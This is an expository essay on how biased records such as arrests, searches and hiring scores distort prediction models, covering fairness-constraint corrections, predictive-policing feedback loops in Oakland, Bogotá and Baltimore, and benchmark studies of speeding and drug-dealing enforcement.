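Predicting whether a search would find contraband is similar to prediction tasks in lending, hiring, education and tax auditing. The records there show whether approved borrowers repaid, how hired applicants performed, what marks admitted students got and what completed audits found. Reversal is possible in all these cases, but only if the outcome itself is sound. Loan repayment is probably a sound outcome, but a performance review isn't if it was written by the same prejudiced manager who made the hiring decision.

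Bail records can bias a model in two opposite directions. Courts learn whether a defendant is rearrested only if a judge releases them. If judges release Black defendants only when they seem especially safe, a model trained on the released defendants will be more lenient toward Black defendants. If police also arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, using rearrest as the label makes the model harsher toward them. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

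Records of past decisions are like the search label, so a model trained on them is expected to inherit any bias in those decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used its old admission files to build a program for sorting applicants. The earlier selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. A medical journal observed that the program was "merely reflecting" bias "already in the system". Rambachan and Roth note that builders of hiring algorithms also commonly use past human decisions as labels.

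Isley and colleagues calculated how much bias such a model inherits by comparing its predictions for two versions of each application, one altered to seem written by a man and the other by a woman. When the bias in the scores depends only on gender, the inherited part of the gap between the two predictions equals the difference in bias between men and women, multiplied by how much the alteration shifts a model's estimated probability that the applicant is male. For text embeddings, that shift was 0.91. If the scores are 2.5 points too high for men and 2.5 points too low for women, the inherited gap is about 4.6 points on the 4-to-20 scale.

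The same experiment shows that a biased model isn't proof of biased records. Trained on the original scores, the embedding model slightly favoured women, by an estimated 0.64 points, even though those scores showed no significant gender gap after adjustment for the officers' measures. The embeddings probably missed some relevant facts that correlate with gender, so the model used gender in their place. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing job-relevant features may also explain why a well-known hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's". That behaviour is usually attributed to biased hiring decisions in the tool's training data.

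Diagnoses and arrests are "searched and found" outcomes. A patient counts as diabetic only if they have the disease and a doctor tests for it. Similarly, a released prisoner usually counts as a recidivist in PATTERN or COMPAS only if they offend and the police catch them. The data record everyone else as healthy or law-abiding. The possibility that training will reverse the bias therefore gives little reassurance about forecasts of arrest, where the theoretical model predicts that the trained system will inherit the bias even if every arrest is justified.

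### Fairness rules that repair the label

When nobody recorded the truth, a correction requires an assumption about how the truth turned into the record. *Ground(less) Truth* separates the prediction model, which links features to an estimated truth, from the measurement model, which links the record to the truth. Builders can test the prediction model on held-out data, but they cannot learn the measurement model from past data, because that data doesn't include the truth.

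Blum and Stangl (2019) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness rule can sometimes compensate for inaccurate labels and make a classifier more accurate. Suppose an employer has accurate records for group A, but assessors have marked 60 per cent of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. Group B makes up a quarter of applicants, and the best possible classifier is correct for 80 per cent of people in each group. Of the people in B whom it would accept, 80 per cent are qualified, but only 32 per cent are labelled qualified. An algorithm that minimises errors on the records will therefore reject everyone in B.

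The employer now adds a rule called *equal opportunity*, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of the people recorded as qualified in each group. Rejecting everyone in B would then require rejecting everyone in A. For each person whom the best classifier would accept, that adds 0.60 recorded errors in A and removes 0.36 in B. Weighted by group size, the increase is 0.45 and the reduction is 0.09, so the algorithm keeps the best classifier. That classifier satisfies the rule even on the biased records, because the assessors' mistakes fell at random among the qualified people in B.

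The full theorem also allows for people missing from the records. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the best classifier's error rate, ν the share of B's qualified people whom assessors mislabelled, and k₊ and k₋ the shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the data. The rule recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)k₊ − ηk₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₋ − η(1 − 2ν)k₊] > 0

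The algorithm rejects everyone if the first condition fails and accepts everyone if the second fails. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias when B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

*Equalised odds* requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates. It fails when assessors mislabel people, because every qualified person they recorded as unqualified counts as a false positive if the classifier accepts them.

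The result assumes that the two groups are equally qualified and equally predictable, and that the mistakes within B are unrelated to any feature. Nobody can confirm this from the records, because a real difference in qualifications can produce the same gap as a biased assessor. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal rates in some settings by citing evidence that arrest rates for certain alleged crimes differ greatly between groups with similar rates of offending. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to many other kinds of data. Their general version still requires that the best classifier already be fair.

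Arrest records would often fall outside these conditions. The missing positives are unrecorded offences, so group B is the group that police watch less, and it may be the majority. If it makes up 70 per cent of the population and the other numbers stay as in the example, the left side of the first condition is about −0.07, and the algorithm would predict that nobody offends. Policing also varies by neighbourhood within each group, which violates the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated to features.

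### Prior beliefs in place of the truth

The Bayesian models of Mikhaeil and colleagues require numerical beliefs about how offending becomes arrests, or how illness becomes a diagnosis, but they don't require the groups to be alike. Records cannot supply these numbers. In the simulated world of arrests and offending, the total effect of neighbourhood policing on arrests is α + γβ, where α is the direct effect, γ is the effect of offending on arrests and β links neighbourhood to offending. Arrest records show only this total, not the separate terms.

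If γ is 0.4, the total effect is 0.40 both when α is 0.40 and β is zero, and when α is 0.32 and β is 0.2. With the other settings unchanged, the two cases produce identical arrest records, but neighbourhood predicts conduct only in the second. More data would never distinguish the two cases, so the untestable assumption is the prior belief about β and γ.

Their correction also works only if the model uses the feature that distorts the record. When they removed neighbourhood from their own model, its accuracy fell slightly and its errors again varied with policing. If the distorting feature is race, anti-discrimination law may prevent builders from using it.

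### Known cases as anchors

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, tried to correct for wrong labels and past decisions together. Their method lets the error rates of the record differ between people who received an intervention and people who did not. If officials record a false positive at rate a and miss a true one at rate m, then

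recorded rate = (1 − m) × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

Anyone who knows a and m can solve this for the true rate. The method estimates them using "anchors". The lowest recorded rate equals a if some people certainly have no risk, and the highest equals 1 − m if some people certainly have the outcome. A known average for the whole population can replace either anchor.

In a simulation with 60,000 cases, a model trained on the true outcomes was 77 per cent accurate. The corrected model was 73–75 per cent accurate when the researchers gave it the right error rates, but 65–69 per cent accurate when it had to estimate them. A model that ignored both problems was 47–56 per cent accurate.

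The anchors held exactly in that simulation, but not in data from an Oregon health insurance experiment, to which the researchers added errors. There, the highest untreated risk of illness predicted by a model trained on the uncorrupted outcomes was about 85 per cent. If the method assumed that someone's risk was 100 per cent, it would estimate that 15 per cent of cases had gone unrecorded, even if none had. The correction performed poorly with that anchor, but well with the zero-risk anchor and a known average. The researchers could identify the wrong anchor only because they had the uncorrupted outcomes.

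The method also assumes *ignorability*, meaning that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues say this is probably their most stringent assumption. Bias reversal needs the opposite, since the officers Rambachan and Roth describe search people because of things that are never recorded. If the Texas troopers had little useful private information, reversal is less likely in data like theirs, but ignorability is easier to defend. Searching people chosen by lottery would remove the need to assume either, because the officer's impressions would not affect whose outcomes enter the data.

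## How a system's own deployments distort its data: feedback-loop models and simulations

The models in the last section learned from a fixed set of records. A system in daily use keeps adding to the records it learns from, so its forecasts can start a feedback loop. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated such a loop with police data from Oakland, California.

### Drug crime in Oakland

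Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because police records of it can be compared with a second source. A US health survey asks people about their drug use, and the officials who run it cannot arrest anyone. Lum and Isaac combined the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches Oakland's demographic make-up, to estimate the number of drug users in each 150-metre square of the city.

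In the 2010 police records, drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and on low incomes. Those neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The survey-based estimates, by contrast, spread drug use across the whole city, roughly in line with population density.

Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), one of the study's two authors replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, at home or at social events. This only partly answers the objection, since a party may be across town and the other 35 per cent of incidents include dealing. Still, drug users would have to travel a great deal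 to account for a 200-fold gap.

### How PredPol's model works

Lum and Isaac gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest sellers of crime forecasts to US police departments. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, explain how it works. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres across and estimates the rate of crime in each box n at time t:

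λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ is high if the box has had many recorded crimes over the past year. The sum runs over the earlier recorded crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. It must be below 1, or the chain of crimes would never die out.

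Nobody knows which crimes set off others, so the software alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each crime belongs to the background or was set off by a particular earlier crime, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate μₙ, θ and ω. In Los Angeles, it did this at 4 a.m. every day with the previous 365 days of records. Officers received a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

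The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where each shock can cause aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) contrasts that use with policing, quoting the remark that for earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere", so an instrument records a tremor wherever it happens. Police officers are not everywhere, and the formula has no term for how many were in a box, so it cannot distinguish a box with more crime from one with more police.

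Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it selected each square. It mostly chose places that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across these groups.

That result is ordinary label bias, which the model reproduces. It involves no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols did not yet affect the records. To add a loop, the researchers raised the number of observed crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the algorithm's predicted crime rate for the targeted squares then grew relative to the rate elsewhere.

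HRDAG notes that this second result doesn't depend on the survey, because extra discoveries in targeted areas would make even initially representative police data unrepresentative. The simulation shows the direction of the loop's effect on the forecasts, but not how large the effect would be in a real city, because the 20 per cent was an assumption.

### One officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn

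Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to something simple enough to solve. One police officer patrols two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, marked with the neighbourhood where it happened. Each day works as follows:

- Somebody draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the neighbourhood marked on it.
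- The ball goes back into the urn.
- If the officer finds a crime, a new ball with the same mark also goes in.

A's share of the balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Crimes that the officer finds on patrol are *discovered incidents*, and those that residents phone in are *reported incidents*. The simplest version of the model leaves out reported incidents.

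The model makes the generous assumption that the police officer finds crime at its true rate in both neighbourhoods and records it honestly, so every ball stands for a real crime. Ensign and colleagues count the outcome as correct if each neighbourhood's share of patrols equals its share of crime.

Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with n_A balls for A and n_B for B, then A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, whose average is n_A/(n_A + n_B). The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn started with those counts and crime were equally common in both areas, the first area's long-run share would average 62 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points, even though each area should get half the patrols.

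The true crime rate has no effect on this result. An area with 62 per cent of the balls gets 62 per cent of the patrols, which on average produce 62 per cent of the new balls, so its share has no tendency to return to 50 per cent. With a shorter history, the outcome depends more on chance. If the urn starts with one ball for each neighbourhood, every long-run split is equally likely.

A simulation of PredPol itself produced a similar result. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random across a map and sent police to the ten top-ranked regions. Clear hot spots had appeared after 48 simulated days, but none formed when they removed the feedback.

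### When one neighbourhood has slightly more crime

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. If A has a share x of the balls, its expected share of the new ones is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x))

This is always less than x unless one neighbourhood already has all the balls. If A starts with half the balls, it gets 47.6 per cent of the new ones, so it gets slightly fewer patrols and then an even smaller share of new balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, whatever the starting counts. The correct split would have been 47.6 per cent for A and 52.4 per cent for B.

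However, "eventually" can be a very long time. In this example, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with 100 balls for each neighbourhood, it will hold about 307,000 balls on its average path before B gets two-thirds of the patrols. With one patrol a day, that would take roughly 8,000 years.

Larger differences in crime and a shorter memory both speed this up. PredPol's software uses only recent records and gives the newest ones more weight. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing each day. They then simulated Oakland's two busiest areas, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first area, which should have received 56.7 per cent.

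### Adding reports from residents

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w_d be the weight the system gives to discovered incidents and w_r the weight it gives to reported ones, with w_d + w_r = 1. Ensign and colleagues again assume, generously, that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate in both areas.

On an average day, A gains w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A balls, where λ_A is its crime rate and x is its share of patrols. B gains w_d λ_B (1 − x) + w_r λ_B. The urn settles down when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

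x = (w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A) / (w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A + w_d λ_B (1 − x) + w_r λ_B)

For Oakland's two busiest areas, with equal weights, this becomes

0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.599, so the busier area ends up with about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7 per cent.

Reports prevent a complete runaway, because an area with no patrols still adds balls to the urn. They also make the starting counts irrelevant in the long run. But the remaining error depends heavily on the weight given to discovered incidents. If that weight is 90 per cent, the same equation gives the busier area 78 per cent of patrols.

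The error also depends on how much the areas' crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues paired the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that has an estimated 2.36 incidents a day. With equal weights, the busiest area gets 66 per cent of patrols when it should get 61 per cent. If two areas have the same crime rate, even a small weight on reports eventually brings the split to 50–50. Ensign and colleagues note that a department gains little from forecasts when crime rates are alike, so the loop does the most damage where forecasts would be most useful.

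### Why accuracy can look good throughout

A department would normally check such a system by comparing its forecast with the next month's records. The long-run share in the equation above is, by definition, the share at which the two agree. When the model forecasts that the busier area will produce 60 per cent of the records, the area does produce 60 per cent, because 60 per cent of the patrols go there. The model therefore has no capability error left, and the whole gap between 60 and 56.7 per cent is target-specification error.

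The check also works badly before that point. The table again covers the neighbourhoods with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent and no reports from residents.

| A's share in the forecast, and of patrols | A's share of the next records | Error against the records | Error against the true share (47.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 25% | 23.3% | 1.7 points | 22.6 points |
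| 5% | 4.6% | 0.4 points | 42.6 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0 points | 47.6 points |

As the forecast moves further from the truth, it matches the records more closely. Someone who retrained the model each month would see its test error fall steadily.

PredPol's developers, Mohler and colleagues, knew that patrols could distort a test of the model's accuracy, so they ran "silent tests" on days when officers were not using its forecasts. In one Los Angeles division, the boxes the model flagged contained 4.7 per cent of recorded crimes on silent days and 3.9 per cent on days when officers used the forecasts. The developers expected such a fall, reasoning that patrols deter crime.

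A feedback loop driven by police discoveries would have raised the figure. But the trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims, so it was unlikely to reveal such a loop. The fall is also small enough to be chance (46 of 986 crimes against 38 of 981). A silent test keeps the forecast from influencing that day's records, but it still compares the forecast with recorded crime, and Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport all these offences.

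### Discarding records to correct the loop

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some discovered incidents. When an officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball for the visited neighbourhood only if the second ball is marked for the other neighbourhood. The system therefore discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in places that police visit more often.

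Suppose neighbourhood A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, neighbourhood B gets the other 10, and the crime rate is 10 per cent in both. On average, the officer finds nine crimes in A and one in B. The system keeps each of A's records with a probability of 10 per cent and each of B's with a probability of 90 per cent, so it keeps an average of 0.9 records from each neighbourhood, which reflects their equal crime rates.

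This works for any split of patrols. The chance of adding a ball for A on a given day is x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance of adding one for B is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so their ratio is always λ_A to λ_B, and the mix of balls in the urn moves towards the true ratio of crime.

In that example, the system discards 82% of records. It could instead keep them all and give each a weight inversely proportional to how often police visit the area, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely to be sampled than others. Reported incidents don't need the filter because they don't depend on where the officer went. When the data include both kinds, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents and give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

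The filter changes only a system's input data, so a department could apply it to software it cannot inspect. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with PredPol's algorithm and the Oakland data. Each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulation sent police to one of two areas, chosen at random with probabilities proportional to the algorithm's forecasts. They repeated the one-year simulation 300 times for each pair of areas.

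Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. Adding reported incidents did not solve the problem. With the filter, the forecasts stayed around the correct shares of 56.7 and 61.0 per cent but were still noisy.

The correction depends on the simulated officer being sent to areas at random. In the Los Angeles trials, officers received the top 20 boxes, with no random selection. If a box never makes the list and officers never happen to pass through it, it has no discovered incidents to reweight. A department using the correction would also have to send some patrols at random.

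### When the records themselves are biased

So far, every record has been truthful. The forecasts went wrong only because police looked in some places more than in others. The correction works because somebody knows how often they looked, but it cannot correct for what officers choose to write down.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have equal crime rates, but officers record every offence they find in A and only half of those they find in B. Without the filter, A eventually gets all the patrols. With it, A gets two-thirds, because the allocation moves towards the ratio of *recorded* offences per patrol, which is two to one. This is closer to the correct equal split, but running the system for longer will not remove the remaining error. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail once discovered and reported incidents no longer follow true crime rates.

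Victims' decisions can add to the bias. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research finding that police in Kensington tended to accept middle-class residents' complaints and reject those of white working-class residents, and that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Most crime data show only the combined result of what residents report and what police accept.

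Small amounts of bias may do little harm. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's developers, altered between 2 and 20 per cent of records to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences. Downgrading noticeably changed the model's fitted parameters only when it was substantial, while upgrading changed them noticeably at 10 per cent. Because the study compared parameters, it does not show what would happen if forecasts based on the altered records directed patrols for months.

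### Bogotá: leaving out what police discover

PredPol's stronger reply to the Oakland study is that it does not use data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, although *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) quotes an email in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among "the crimes we predict". The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, say that they rely on victims' reports. If a system uses only reported incidents, and residents everywhere are equally likely to report crime, the urn model produces no feedback loop.

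In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined what happens when residents report crime at different rates, using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime in the previous half-year ranged from 5 to 18 per cent, and the share of those victims who had reported it ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

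Usaquén, for example, had more victims per resident than Kennedy but fewer reports per resident. In Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents were victims and 13 per cent of victims went to the police, which gives about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13 per cent of residents were victims and 28 per cent of victims reported the crime, which gives about 3.6.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these figures, then removed crimes at random to represent those that went unreported. They trained a model like PredPol's on about four years of data and had it choose each day the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime, about 5.7 per cent of the city. To favour the model, they generated the crimes with the same kind of process that it assumes. When trained on all crimes, including unreported ones, it placed roughly the right number of hot spots in every district.

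When the model trained only on reported crimes, it predicted 20 per cent of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy for the model to select it. A much simpler model based on moving averages had the same problem, so the cause lies in the data rather than in PredPol's formula.

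The model's mistakes did not depend consistently on a district's wealth. Usaquén, where the model missed most hot spots, is one of the richest districts, while the over-policed districts ranged from middle class to working class. The researchers had no data on race, but they cite US research in which Black victims of assault by Black offenders were more likely to call the police than victims in other racial pairings. It would therefore be wrong to assume that unequal reporting always sends police towards poor or minority neighbourhoods, or always away from them.

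Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by its district's exact reporting rate, which a real police force would not have. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the correct figure, but the model often picked the wrong squares within those districts. When few victims in a district report crimes, chance has a large effect on which squares the reports come from, and dividing all the district's forecasts by the same rate does not remove that effect.

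A proper correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas. Ordinary victim surveys also record where people live, which may not be where the crime took place. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares the records of similar areas to find suspicious gaps without a survey, but cautions that these differences are not estimates of how much crime is missing.

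### Baltimore: a gap that sometimes shrank or reversed

The Bogotá simulation has unequal reporting but no feedback loop, since its patrols never affect the data. Semsar and colleagues simulated Baltimore with a feedback loop and real crime records. They also compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. This comparison matters because a department that gives up forecasting software must still decide where to send its officers, and may use the same records to do so.

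They represented hot-spot policing with two versions of a standard method for smoothing past crimes into a map, one using the last month of records and the other using a year or more. On the first day, all three methods worked from the full crime history. After that, a crime entered the data only if a simulated officer detected it or a resident reported it. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime, so k officers together had a 1 − 0.5^k chance.

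The researchers ran each method for 300 days in eight scenarios. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the share of crimes that residents reported (none or 40 per cent), and the type of crime (all offences or only aggravated assault). They measured accuracy as the share of all crimes in the city's records that officers detected.

PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios and did best on the main measure of racial fairness in six. For that measure, the researchers divided each neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime and compared the averages for mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods. But the differences between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios under PredPol, in six under the one-month method and in three under the one-year method. By the last day, the one-year method was the most accurate in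 six scenarios.

The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods was less predictable. Under PredPol, it grew in six scenarios on the main measure, but in only four when the researchers compared shares of police without adjusting for crime. Where the gap shrank, police had started concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were drifting towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect the gap would have reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had run longer, but they did not test this.

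The direction of the drift also depended on the type of crime. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all offences included, it moved them towards White neighbourhoods, including Mount Vernon and Canton, in most scenarios. The urn model cannot produce such reversals, because its crime rates never change. In Baltimore's records, crime moved around during the year, and new reports could draw police away from an earlier hot spot.

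Scenarios that spread police more evenly across neighbourhoods, relative to crime, tended to be more accurate. The racial gap, however, had no clear relationship with accuracy, so a city could not assume that the more accurate system would also have the smaller racial gap.

These comparisons treat the city's database as a complete list of offences, which Semsar and colleagues acknowledge it is not. If police had recorded crime more fully in some neighbourhoods than in others, extra patrols in those neighbourhoods would look justified in the simulation. The simulation also gives every neighbourhood the same 40 per cent reporting rate, so the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá cannot arise in it.

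### What simulations cannot show

None of these simulations includes the possibility that patrols prevent crime, although police departments give prevention as the reason for patrols. Deterrence would weaken a loop driven by discoveries, since a heavily patrolled area would have fewer crimes to discover. It could also create a different distortion. Akpinar and colleagues warn that if patrols succeed and reports fall, the model may send the police elsewhere because they were effective.

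Patrols may also affect reporting, which would make reported incidents less independent of the feedback loop than the urn model assumes. Isaac cites a study of 26 large US cities in which a 10 per cent larger police force was associated with a 1.5 per cent higher reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites research from Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. More policing could therefore raise or lower the number of reports, depending on how the police behave.

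Newer simulations include some of these effects. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models Bolivia, makes reporting depend on trust in institutions and lets patrols both reduce crime and push it into other areas. It tracks simulated crimes separately from simulated reports, so when a reform makes people more willing to call the police, the extra reports are not mistaken for extra crime. But each added effect needs a value for its strength, and the simulation's results can change with that value.

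The feedback loop also depends on how officers behave. They may ignore the map, or look harder for offences in places it marks as dangerous. Semsar and colleagues note that their detection formula leaves out this extra vigilance, which would strengthen the loop. Only observing a real department can establish how its officers respond and what share of its records comes from their own discoveries.

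The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that there had been few independent studies of predictive policing because the companies had not released their raw data. It also pointed out that the Oakland study used PredPol's published algorithm, not predictions the company had sent to a police department. Field trials can measure what happens after officers receive real forecasts, as Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) did for arrests in Los Angeles.

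## Comparing enforcement records with what people did

In the simulations, researchers had to assume how far police records depart from real conduct. Measuring the gap requires a second source of information about the same conduct, called a *benchmark*, that does not depend on whom the police chose to stop. Police files rarely contain one, because officers who see an offence and take no action usually don't record it.

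Population figures are easy to get but make a poor benchmark. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected records of more than 60 million state patrol stops from 20 US states for *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*. Relative to their share of the driving-age population, Black drivers were stopped more often than white drivers, and Hispanic drivers less often. But population counts don't measure how much, or how fast, each group drives.

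### Speeding, measured by phone

In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) measured speeding directly, using telematics data, which record a vehicle's position and speed over time. The data covered about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten US cities in 2019 and early 2020. For each police beat, the researchers calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour (about 9 miles an hour) over the limit. This share had almost no correlation (0.04) with the proportion of non-White residents.

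The researchers then compared the driving data with nearly 800,000 speeding stops, using a model of this form:

expected stops = driving time × e^(β × non-White share + effect of speeding + effect of city and year)

A positive β means that beats with more non-White residents have more stops than the driving there would predict. The average β across the ten cities was 0.34, so a beat where 75 per cent of residents are non-White has about 20 per cent more speeding stops than a beat with the same driving where 75 per cent are White. Without the adjustment for speeding, the difference would be about 33 per cent.

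β varied widely between cities. In Mesa, Arizona, it was 2.16, so the first beat would have nearly three times as many stops as the second. In Houston it was −1.18, so the first beat would have about 45 per cent fewer. The Houston figure is fragile, since it was about zero under a slightly different statistical model.

Much of the variation seems to come from where officers wait for speeding drivers. In every city, areas with 10 per cent of the population had between 56 and 76 per cent of the speeding stops. In a segregated city, moving officers from a few roads to a few others could create a large racial gap in stops, or reverse one, even if every officer treats all drivers alike.

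The driving data did not include drivers' race, so the study compares neighbourhoods rather than people. It also assumes that speeding patterns are stable, because some of the stops took place years before the trips (in Mesa, from 2014 to 2016). People who use a driving app may be unusually careful, but this would distort the comparison only if they were more so in some beats than in others. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from another company, TomTom, the cities still differed and the average gap was larger.

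In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues studied 222,838 people who drove for Lyft in Florida between 2017 and 2020. They calculated the drivers' speeds from the positions Lyft's app transmits every ten seconds, matched the drivers to state records of speeding tickets, and compared individuals travelling at the same speed in the same places. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines.

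The Florida study holds location constant, so it leaves out any effect of sending more officers to minority neighbourhoods, the effect the ten-city study measured. A city could have either bias without the other. If it had both, ticket counts would overstate minority drivers' speeding for two separate reasons.

The Florida result rests on only about 1,400 tickets, according to Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Lyft drivers have a strong reason to obey the law and speed less than other people. The researchers had to infer most drivers' race with a model that uses profile pictures and other data. If the model's mistakes are random, they probably make the measured gap too small.

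Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to prejudice because white and minority drivers had similar rates of accidents and repeat speeding. By those two measures, officers were not singling out more dangerous drivers. Whatever the officers' motive, a model trained on the tickets would learn that minority drivers speed more, even where they don't.

Insurers already use this label, typically raising a driver's premium after a speeding ticket. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023), a brief on an earlier version of the study, also draws a lesson for forecasts of reoffending. Past research commonly finds higher recidivism among minorities, but the researchers found no difference in repeat speeding and concluded that recidivism "conflates reoffense rates with the amount of policing". They suggest speed cameras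 as a less selective source of tickets, although somebody must still decide where to put the cameras.

### Drug dealing, described by buyers

*Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett, 2004) relied on buyers' accounts of drug dealing. Over two weeks in April 2002, surveyors at five needle exchanges asked people which drugs they had obtained and the race of whoever had supplied them. Beckett analysed 553 responses describing 909 deliveries and compared them with police reports of 2,146 arrests for delivering serious drugs between January 1999 and April 2001, all resulting from undercover purchases, search warrants and other planned operations.

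| Drug | Black suppliers, according to buyers | Black people among those arrested | White suppliers, according to buyers | White people among those arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 7.5% | 16% | 55% | 45% |
| Methamphetamine | 7% | 9% | 82% | 64% |
| Crack cocaine | 47% | 79% | 41% | 9% |

The heroin figures are the most reliable because they are based on 464 deliveries and 356 arrests. Only 32 people in the survey described buying crack, and police made only 11 delivery arrests for methamphetamine. Beckett estimated that Black people who delivered heroin were 2.8 times as likely to be arrested for it as white people who did so.

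The focus on crack had an even larger effect. Across all serious drugs, 64 per cent of the people arrested were Black, in a city where Black people made up about 8 per cent of residents. About three-quarters of the arrests involved crack, although Beckett estimated that crack accounted for only about a third of outdoor drug deals. State law treated delivery of heroin and cocaine as equally serious. If Y is "delivered a serious drug", arrest records undercount people who dealt heroin, most of whom were white or Latino. A model trained to predict such arrests would reproduce both the focus on crack and the racial gap in arrests for each drug.

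The survey's main assumption is that the people who supply needle-exchange clients resemble the city's other suppliers. Clients are poorer than many drug users, and only 47 per cent of those surveyors approached took part. Beckett thinks the survey undercounts better-off white users, who can buy needles at a pharmacy, so the true gap may be larger. She prepared the study for lawyers defending people charged with drug dealing, but based her conclusions on an independent review of the evidence.

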